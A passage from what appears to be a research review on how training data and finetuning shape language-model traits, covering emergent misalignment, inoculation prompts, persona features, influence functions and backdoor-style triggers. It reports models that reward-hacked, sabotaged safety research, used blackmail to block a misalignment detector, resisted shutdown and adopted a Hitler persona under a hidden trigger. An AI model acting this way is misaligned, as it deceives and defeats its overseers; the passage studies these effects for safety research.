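*Value Drifts* (2025), by contrast, finds that supervised finetuning sets a model's values and that standard preference training changes them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express similar values. The Olmo 3 result suggests that this depends on the dataset. A forecaster therefore has to compare the two answers in each pair, since cautious preferred answers teach a model little caution if the rejected answers are just as cautious.

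Further preference training on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo 3 less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but still much more harmful than what the model would have written on its own. The effect of a document therefore depends on the model's existing behaviour as well as on the document.

The ranking calls for some caution because, for many values, the highest-scoring answers were refusals. For example, refusing a request could count as strong support for intellectual property rights. Much of the apparent change in values may therefore be a change in how often the model refuses. On new questions designed to avoid refusals, the safety-related values still tended to move together, but less strongly.

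### Stated and enacted values

The trading experiment shows that asking a model about its values can be a very poor way to check whether the effect of the documents has survived. Baines and colleagues quizzed the two charter models that had followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time. The two models' answers about its rules were about equally accurate, and they recited the rules equally readily when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to put rules before profit in everyday questions, such as whether to order from a cheaper supplier or from one who is owed the order under a fairness policy.

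The Gemma 4 model trained by reinforcement learning showed the same gap within single answers. Its written reasoning sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that had appeared only in the documents, used the charter to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In another test, a reminder that only named the charter made no significant difference, but one that listed the rules in full did. Evidently, a model that can recite a rule on request may still not apply it during a task.

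In the work by Jose and Stastny, a model was trained on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Once it had learned to cheat, it scored worse than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents on all ten components of the misalignment measure. A forecast based on its stated beliefs would have predicted the opposite, because after training on the documents the model rated its own cheating answers more favourably, which should have weakened the link between cheating and bad character. Testing its actions would have given some warning. Even before it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the original model in a test where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misalignment.

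Stated knowledge is sometimes a good guide to behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of constitution documents, those that remembered the constitution better also gave answers more in line with it and blackmailed less often. After training on the documents, these models had only a small amount of general chat training, with nothing comparable to the 164 examples that favoured profit over the charter.

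## Training one trait and seeing which others follow

Researchers can write documents about an AI that link traits they choose, or they can look for links that a model already has. To find existing links, they finetune the model to show one behaviour, then measure many others that the finetuning data never mentions. They also finetune a control model on similar data without the behaviour, which shows how much finetuning alone changes a model. If human text links careless code with malice, and the model has learned the link, training it to write careless code should make it more malicious without changing, for example, its taste in music.

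The result is evidence about the corpus only if someone also shows that human text links the trained behaviour to the traits that changed. This is hard to do after the experiment, because almost any two traits seem related once we have seen them change together.

### From insecure code to Hitler's favourite composer

The design became common after Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. They finetuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

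*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so neither training on code nor the flaws themselves were enough to cause it.

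In the interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained why the model might learn more than the narrow habit. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and pretraining text contains hardly any like it. A generally malicious assistant fits the same examples and is more probable to begin with. Evans added that this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

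In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues removed the bad behaviour from the data altogether. In one experiment from their *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a model trained on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The model that came to identify as Hitler, from the same paper, was finetuned on 90 answers that matched Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between two markers, and the model behaved normally unless a prompt contained that instruction. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time in tests by Dubiński and colleagues. According to Evans, the model also talked about reclaiming territory for Germany, although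 the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data. The method also worked for US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often on the web.

This result is better evidence than the insecure-code result that the links come from text. A general tendency to give worse answers could produce both flawed code and bad advice, but it couldn't connect a favourite composer to a territorial claim. The researchers also chose the details to match Hitler's biography, so the association was on record before the training. However, the association is with one famous person, and only the combination of details identifies him. Counting how often Wagner's name appears near talk of conquest would therefore predict the result poorly.

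### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Reward hacking can be used to test whether a learned link between traits causes one to spread to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. For example, when the researchers used it for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, although the model kept hacking.

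This line is an inoculation prompt, like those described earlier. The model cheated and earned rewards with or without it, so the line mainly changed what the cheating implied about the model's character. If broader misalignment were only a by-product of the network changes that cheating requires, adding one sentence to the prompt should have made little difference. The result suggests that the model had learned, most likely from human text, to associate forbidden cheating with bad character.

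Jose and Stastny also prevented the broader misalignment in this way, using Llama 3.3 70B. In their runs without the line, misalignment rose as the model began to hack, and it did not rise if the model never learned to hack. But Golechha and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

The line may also hide some of the misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note that the answers were for a class. They also retrained the Hitler model with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training prompt. The new models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time when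 the prompt included the line, and almost never when it didn't. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made them claim to be Hitler, so the models had partly learned to respond to the line's wording instead of its meaning.

Unlike in these experiments, Anthropic's model learned from its own answers, and those answers included written reasoning. Both differences seem to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested them separately by training models to answer trivia questions falsely. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers, other misalignment appeared only under the exact training prompt, at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Written reasoning also reduced the effect, but neither change eliminated it. Some of the 75–90% reduction could therefore reflect misalignment that remains but that the standard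 tests no longer trigger.

Any experiment of this kind can miss a trait that has spread. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. Testing only with questions about road trips would not have revealed this.

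### Why some behaviour stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* why some behaviour remains tied to the prompt it was trained under. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. Training under a distant prompt mostly changes the local persona.

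They finetuned 120 models from two small ones, training each to mention goblins, reason briefly, flatter the user or hack rewards under one of 15 system prompts. Before finetuning, they ran the original models on 10,000 web texts and measured how far each system prompt moved the average internal state compared with having no system prompt. After finetuning, they calculated how much more common the behaviour was under the training prompt than under other prompts. This difference tended to be larger when the training prompt had moved the internal state farther, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

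Zhao and colleagues also deliberately changed a prompt's distance from the default. A model taught to flatter under a "playful" prompt flattered 26 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. When they first taught the model to answer the playful prompt as it would answer without one, the gap shrank to 5.6 points. Teaching it to answer like some other character, such as an amnesiac, moved the prompt only part of the way towards the default, and the gap shrank to between 11 and 14 points.

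A forecaster could use this distance because it is available before finetuning. But it predicts how many prompts a behaviour will reach, not which other traits will come with it. The distance also complicates the reframing test. A line saying that hacking is acceptable gives cheating an innocent reason, but it may also move the training prompt away from the default, which could confine what the model learns to similar prompts regardless of what the line means. Researchers could separate the two effects by using a line that moves the prompt equally far but is unrelated to hacking. If that line also prevented the broader misalignment, the test would no longer be good evidence that the model links cheating with bad character.

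### Traits from people in stories

In *Story Imprinting*, a fictional human performs the trained behaviour, rather than the assistant as in the experiments so far. The user asks for a story, and the assistant writes one about two people. As described earlier, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and none with polite ones after training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed sabotage after an insult. Another model played the user, in twelve situations that the stories didn't cover. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant gave safe advice at first but recommended bypassing the breaker after an insult. The assistant sabotaged users more often when a third of the stories showed sabotage.

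A preference that a model learns from stories can spread to tasks the stories don't mention. Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, was given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after training on neutral stories, 66% after stories in which the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets, and 16% after stories that suggested they disliked them. The next choice was between logic puzzles and finding something comforting to read or watch, neither of which appeared in the stories. The version trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets chose the puzzles 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the version trained on helpers who seemed to dislike them. This fits the common idea that people who enjoy spreadsheets also enjoy puzzles, though the researchers did not measure how often text links the two.

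To find out which characters the assistant copies, researchers put two kinds of helper in the same training set and gave each kind its own odd habit, such as mentioning bees or crows when told not to do something. They then swapped the habits and repeated the training, in case one habit was easier to learn.

| Characters compared | Assistant shows the first character's habit | Assistant shows the second character's habit |
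|---|---|---|
| Helpful, dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Gives help, asks for help | about 30% | about 20% |
| Elite university, less selective university | 49.6% | 21.7% |

When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the model switched to the dismissive character's habit. So it had learned both habits and used the one that matched its current persona.

The result for universities is the most surprising, since ordinary post-training does not teach an assistant that it attended an elite university such as Yale. The researchers left a blank in each story, for example on a cup or a sweatshirt, and added the university's name last, so that the characters did not differ in any other way. Beliefs followed the same pattern. When elite characters argued for putting future generations first, the assistant took that side in 54.8% of free answers, compared with 27.5% when the universities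 were assigned at random. When elite characters argued for people alive today, it favoured future generations in 21.1%. A test with choices between charities gave a less clear result, because training with random universities moved the answers almost as far towards future generations as training in which elite characters held that view.

The researchers think these results may conflict with the Persona Selection Model. A third-person story about two people is not direct evidence of the assistant's character. Pretraining text is also unlikely to contain a helpful adviser who mentions bees whenever someone says "don't", so finetuning had no such persona to select. The researchers suggest the model instead learns which behaviour follows a certain internal state, and repeats that behaviour when a conversation puts it in a similar state.

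A defender of the Persona Selection Model could reply that the stories teach the model something new about helpful people, and that the assistant is one of them. Either way, the assistant can acquire a trait that earlier pretraining text did not link to helpfulness. A forecaster would need to know which characters the assistant resembles, then check what those characters do in the new text.

Preliminary experiments also cast doubt on the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis's prediction that AI characters should influence an AI assistant more than human characters do. Stories about AIs did not have a significantly larger effect than stories about humans. All of these results come from concentrated sets of stories. The habits transferred much more weakly when the researchers trained a base model on stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text.

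### Good behaviour can spread too

If a model has learned that bad traits go together, it may have learned the same about good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. On 53 tests that the researchers had not trained for, the resulting model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. It did better on 44 of the tests and significantly worse on three.

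In a narrower version, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score on a test of whether it avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

Merely discussing ethically difficult situations was not enough to improve the model significantly. When Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that kept the varied conversations from the first version but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the good traits improved seven. The trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

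This kind of spread is less surprising than a jump from insecure code to praise for Nazis, because admitting that it can't verify a medical study and reporting honestly on its code may be signs of the same trait in a model. The researchers accept this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of aligned behaviour.

They also measured how strongly scores on the tests correlate across OpenAI's existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two alignment tests was only 0.107, although their own test of good traits correlated with the others at 0.25. Few forecasters would have expected improvements on 44 of 53 tests from correlations that weak. However, these are correlations between models, and developers often train several good behaviours into a model at once, so the correlations don't measure how often the traits appear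 together in text.

### Finetuning can blur the characters

In most of the accounts so far, finetuning changes which character a model plays or what that character does. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful finetuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They asked models to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 roles, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated each question ten times. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) in 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and in 73% after. Its answers to the same question in the same role also varied more after the training. It still followed simple instructions perfectly, so it had not just become bad at the task.

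They also compared the misaligned models with original models told to play a toxic character. The models playing a toxic character rated care and fairness low, while the misaligned models, which were given no role, mostly rated these and the other moral values high. So training on insecure code had not simply brought out the kind of toxic character that the original models would play.

Some of the loss of nuance comes from finetuning itself, rather than from a link in human text. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings in 48% of its answers even after training on secure code. Across four models, consistency fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, so an experiment without the secure control would have wrongly attributed most of the drop to the code being insecure.

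*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes a different explanation for where harmful answers appear, based on how similar a question is to the finetuning prompts. The researchers measured this similarity using the base model's internal activity, before any harmful training. The closer a test question was to the centre of the finetuning prompts, the more misaligned the model's answers were after finetuning. If finetuning had switched the model to an evil persona everywhere, this distance should have mattered less. Costa and Vicente note that when the researchers told a model to be evil, its answers depended on distance in a different way. Under this explanation, a forecaster may need to compare situations as well as traits. The pretraining corpus still matters, because pretraining largely determines which prompts a model represents as similar.

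### Did anyone measure the link first?

None of these studies counted anything in a pretraining corpus before training a model. The claim that human text links insecure code with malice is an inference from the model's behavior. The university experiment deliberately works backwards, using the spread of habits to infer which people the assistant resembles. That may reveal something about the model, but the same result can't also confirm that resemblance predicts the spread. Jose and Stastny came a little closer. They showed that learning to hack did not, by itself, make Llama reason more about consequences when it judged moral questions, but that it did after Llama was trained on documents linking the two.

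The best attempt at a prior measurement uses human psychology in place of text. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 24 traits, one at a time, with 50 examples each, and measured how all the other traits changed. They also matched each trait to its nearest equivalent in personality research and had Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see the results, record how strongly each pair goes together in people. If narcissism and power-seeking go together in people, for example, training on narcissism should have increased power-seeking.

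The correlations between traits in people predicted the changes weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean that the predicted and actual changes were in the same order). For the pairs listed as most strongly related in people, it was 0.41. A cruder method did better, with a correlation of 0.58. For each trait, the researchers took its average change when they trained the same model on other traits, and used that as the forecast whatever the new training was about. This suggests that much of the apparent spread from one trait to another would have happened whichever trait they trained. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to show less care for users after almost any finetuning, and its changes as a whole moved it back towards its base model.

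A fairer test of human psychology would subtract this general drift and see how well the correlations predict what remains. But some of the predictions were in the wrong direction. Training a model to cooperate made it more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring towards users, while personality research predicts the opposite. The effects of ordinary finetuning on examples also correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning for the same traits. Both methods started from the same pretraining corpus, so no corpus statistic could explain the difference. The best forecast came from running the same finetuning on the other models, which gave a correlation of 0.71.

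Correlations among people are also a poor substitute for corpus counts, because questionnaires describe how traits go together in the people who fill them in, whereas a corpus includes villains, gossip and advertising. Claude was also recalling the research rather than measuring anything. The 0.32 therefore does not estimate how well text statistics would do, which Hunter and colleagues did not test.

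Some traits spread without any plausible link in text. In research that Evans describes to Qureshi, a model taught to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers contained traces of the first model's internal workings. Counting how often owls appear with numbers in text would not help predict this result.

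Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used this kind of transfer, along with automated search, to find more such cases. Their paper, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, presents 6,575 finetuning datasets that look ordinary but produce behaviour such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers identified the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. Ye and colleagues selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data has surprising effects. But the model's higher score suggests that many of the datasets contain clues that people miss, some of which may be associations from pretraining text.

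Researchers could test this directly with an existing pretrained model. They could take a public corpus that identifies its authors, such as an archive of programming forums, and have a language model score each author's posts for insecure code, spite, dishonesty and a range of other traits. The PMI between insecure code and each other trait, calculated by author, would rank the traits by how much they should change. After publishing the ranking, the researchers could take a model pretrained on that corpus, finetune it to write insecure code, and check whether the ranking predicts the changes better than the average drift does.

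## Tracing traits inside the model back to documents

Finetuning can show that two traits change together, but not which training text caused the link. To find that text, some researchers locate the internal activity that represents a trait, test whether it affects behaviour, and look for documents that produce it. Others start from a single answer and estimate how much each training document contributed to it.

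### Directions, features and steering

As a model reads or writes, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait direction is a pattern of changes to these numbers that accompanies a trait. To find the direction for evil, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had a model continue texts about Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and texts about a harmless character. A second model removed continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining evil continuations and subtracted the average over the harmless ones, which mostly cancels out whatever the two groups share, such as grammar and subject matter.

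The direction might accompany evil text without helping to produce it. To test this, researchers add it to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions:

new activations = old activations + c × direction

The number c sets the strength of the push. If a positive c makes the answers more evil, the direction has a causal role, and a negative c should make an evil model less evil. A strong push in almost any direction can garble a model's output, so researchers also score coherence and compare the results with those from random directions.

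A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without anyone naming a trait first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds the activations at each token by adding up a few of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used one for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active at any token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is most active, and they can steer the model with it as with any other direction.

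### Traits form early

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) from 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints, the model could not write coherently enough for the extraction to work, so the representations may have formed sooner.

The direction for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of training. The researchers think that traits emerge in order of how common and how simple they are in pretraining text. However, they didn't count anything in the corpus to test this, and four traits are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

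Directions from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final direction was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Post-training changed how strongly the traits could show, and preference training in particular weakened the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy. Results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, except that directions for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

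Directions for evil and flattery form early, so a model has them long before a developer adds documents about AI late in training. These documents probably link existing traits to AIs instead of teaching the traits themselves, which may be why a fairly small amount of text can have a large effect.

### The assistant's closest relatives

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that marks the assistant. They had three post-trained models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, then again as the default assistant. The direction from the average role to the default assistant closely matched the main way the roles differed. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The assistant was on the same side as the reviewers and consultants, close to the extreme.

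To see what this direction represented before post-training, the researchers extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then continued openings such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the continuations described therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Traits such as friendliness and kindness also appeared more often in self-descriptions.

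Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits its traits mainly from helpful people in the pretraining text, and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. This fits the experiments in *Story Imprinting*, where the assistant took on habits from helpful human characters. But the openings suit human speakers better than fictional computers, so the test may understate a link with AI characters.

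A position on this axis leaves much of the character undetermined. Lu and colleagues gave a model various roles and then made harmful requests. The further a role had moved the model from the assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the model complied more as the demon.

### A feature for bad characters

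Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after finetuning on bad advice, which produces emergent misalignment. They steered with each of 1,000 features that had become more active and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models.

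The researchers propose that finetuning on bad advice amplifies a toxic character from pretraining, an explanation that resembles the Persona Selection Model. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. A forecaster who counted villains but not satire would therefore miss some of the relevant text.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the finetuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The warning requires a finetuned model, so it can't replace a forecast from text, but a developer could use it to detect that an apparently harmless dataset is close to causing misalignment.

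The quotations don't show where GPT-4o learned the feature. The researchers looked for them in a public text collection, not in GPT-4o's training data, and a passage can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it.

### From features to web pages and back

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole path from documents to features to behaviour. They finetuned copies of four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same fields. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

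The researchers compared features in the two kinds of copy and chose 126 by hand, mostly because their descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, mockery or refusals. Steering with 25 of them produced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3, is active on requests to act as an uncensored or evil assistant. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after finetuning. The strongest features in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen reached 35%, 25% and 16%.

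As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that finetuning had changed most. These features produced an average of 0.2% misalignment or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the hand-picked features. How much a feature changed during finetuning did not predict how much misalignment it produced when used for steering, so ranking features by that change alone would have selected many that do nothing.

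For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web pages from Olmo 3's published pretraining data by the feature's average activation across the page. The top pages for several features included fan-site descriptions of villains and text about domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present harm as self-defence. The top pages for sarcasm features were mocking or cynical writing on many subjects. For some features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top pages, so a count by topic would have missed what the pages had in common.

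If such pages gave the model its bad characters, training on them again might bring those characters out. The researchers finetuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its features, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, they also made a cleaner dataset by having one language model write a user question to fit each page and another remove web clutter while keeping the page's content and tone. In a third dataset, a language model used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows results for Gemma 3 at the same learning rate, with the bad medical advice for comparison.

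| Finetuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice (5,400 examples) | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Cleaned web pages (1,000) | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers based on the same pages (1,000) | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The cleaned pages did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models tested. The models stayed aligned under gentle training and mostly became incoherent under stronger training. The new question-and-answer pairs did cause some misalignment, even when the pages behind them came from another model's feature. For example, Gemma 2 reached 10.8% misalignment after training on pairs based on Gemma 3's pages.

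The content of the pages still mattered. Questions and answers based on the selected pages produced 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 6.3% in Gemma 2, compared with 4.0% and 3.8% for random web pages at the same learning rate.

### Why the pages failed

This is a problem for anyone hoping to predict behaviour directly from text. The search had found the right kind of content by every measure available before the behaviour test. The human-written pages activated features with a proven causal role, and training on them made those features more active. A forecast based on either measurement would have wrongly predicted that these pages would produce clear misalignment.

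Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant instead of creating a new one. A document in which the assistant answers a question badly makes that connection directly, while a fan page about a villain may only teach the model more about villains. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Many Are My Names*, which studies a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They found that the model keeps a core of features associated with the assistant when it plays a role, but that characters in the stories it writes lack this core. However, the finding involved few features, and *Story Imprinting* shows that habits can cross from story characters to the assistant, so the separation can't be absolute. The characters in those stories were often helpful advisers, who have more in common with an assistant than a comic-book villain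 does.

**Format** could explain the failure without involving personas. The cleaned pages came with user questions, but a blog post isn't written as an answer, and models trained on the raw pages often responded to questions with more web text. Yet a chat format can't be necessary in general, because the documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining worked without it. Those documents showed an AI making a decision, and there were far more of them.

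The number of examples probably explains part of the gap between these datasets and the bad medical advice, which had more than five times as many. It can't explain why the new questions and answers worked better than the cleaned pages, since there were 1,000 of each.

Training on human phrasing may have damaged the models in a way that hid the effect. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so a model that writes nonsense can't score high. When Gemma 3 was trained on the cleaned pages, 4.6% of all its test answers were misaligned, but only 68% were coherent, so the misalignment rate among coherent answers was 6.7%. With the new question-and-answer pairs, that rate was 11.5%. In Gemma 2 the order reversed, with 8.6% for the cleaned pages and 7.5% for the new pairs. I would not read much into that reversal, because random human-written pages also produced low misalignment and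 high incoherence.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they finetuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, including bad mathematics and insecure code. Misalignment rose only when incoherence also rose, and the toxic persona feature's activation barely changed. When a language model lightly reworded four of these datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Machine phrasing therefore doesn't cause misalignment by itself, though it seems to keep a model coherent enough for other effects to show.

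**The proxy corpus** limits the search more than the finetuning does. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues can say what kind of text activates a feature, but not whether the model was trained on the pages in the proxy corpus. They also took equal numbers of pages from 24 topics, so the sample can't show how common such text is on the web.

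The failure doesn't show that these pages are harmless in pretraining, where a model is trained on far more of this text and doesn't yet have an assistant persona. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run the direct test, which would be to add or remove the pages during pretraining and then measure both the features and the assistant's behaviour.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much more likely an answer would become if the training set contained one more copy of a document. Let f be the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, L the model's loss on the document, and H the curvature of the total loss over the corpus. The higher the curvature, the less one more document moves the parameters. The influence is −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L, where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, H is 8, and raising the parameter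 by one unit would raise f by 2 and lower L by 0.3. One more copy of the document then raises the parameter by 0.3 / 8 = 0.0375. This raises f by 2 × 0.0375 = 0.075, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^0.075, or about 1.08.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced one answer in which an early Anthropic assistant planned paperclip production "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent", including defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model, the most influential passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One of them had an influence of 0.075, as in the example. If influences added up, it would take about 92 such passages to make the answer a thousand times more likely. Passages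 with an influence above 0.1 were rare, so the model's answers seem to draw on many documents.

In another case, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The influential passages were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, and the top one featured a lonely computer called Hal. But another described a man close to death in a desert and didn't mention AI, so a search for text about machines that resist shutdown would have missed it. In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages mostly just shared words with the answer. For the paperclip plan, one was the word "paper" repeated. Counting words may therefore describe small models better than large ones.

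These results support the idea that some of what an assistant says comes from AI characters and essays about AI. However, Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for pretrained models, which were also smaller than the assistant that gave the answers. The calculation can help explain why such an answer was possible before post-training, but not why the assistant gave it.

The method takes a lot of computation. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it, and they need a separate gradient for every document they check. For most answers, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, which was only a fraction of the corpus. Some passages scored high because of a few tokens but looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether these scores were errors. The formula also describes small changes around the final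 parameters, so it can miss how a document shaped the model early in training.

Finetuning sets are small enough that researchers can check influence scores by removing examples and retraining. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. An Olmo 3 model finetuned on the full set gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples changed this rate little. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Because all the examples were harmful, counting the harmful ones would have predicted the same rate after each removal.

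Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential. Influential advice tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. Other methods may give different answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines trait directions with influence functions to improve accuracy. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete account, and that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

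The larger difficulty for forecasting is that the calculation starts from a model that already shows the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues used answers from the misaligned model to score the advice that had misaligned it. A developer could try using one model's scores to choose data for the next, but scores from other models separated the examples less well than Olmo's own. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models tended to rank the examples in opposite orders.

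## Forecasts made before the behaviour is measured

Influence scores start from a model that already misbehaves, so they come too late for a developer who is still choosing training data. Several groups have tried to predict a behaviour before anyone measures it. Some methods require an already finetuned model, and others require access to a model's activations or a record of earlier finetuning results. All of them predict the effects of finetuning, and none uses statistics from a pretraining corpus.

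### From one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues predict how far a trait will spread from the subject a model was trained on to another subject. They fit the line

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the share of answers that show the trait in the training subject and p_out is the share in the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and it means that the line can never predict an impossible rate.

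Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.5 for unsafe advice that spreads from medicine to home repair. If a finetuned model gives unsafe medical advice half the time, the right-hand side is −0.8, which corresponds to 21% unsafe advice on home repair. If the medical rate is 84%, the right-hand side is about −0.3, which corresponds to 38%.

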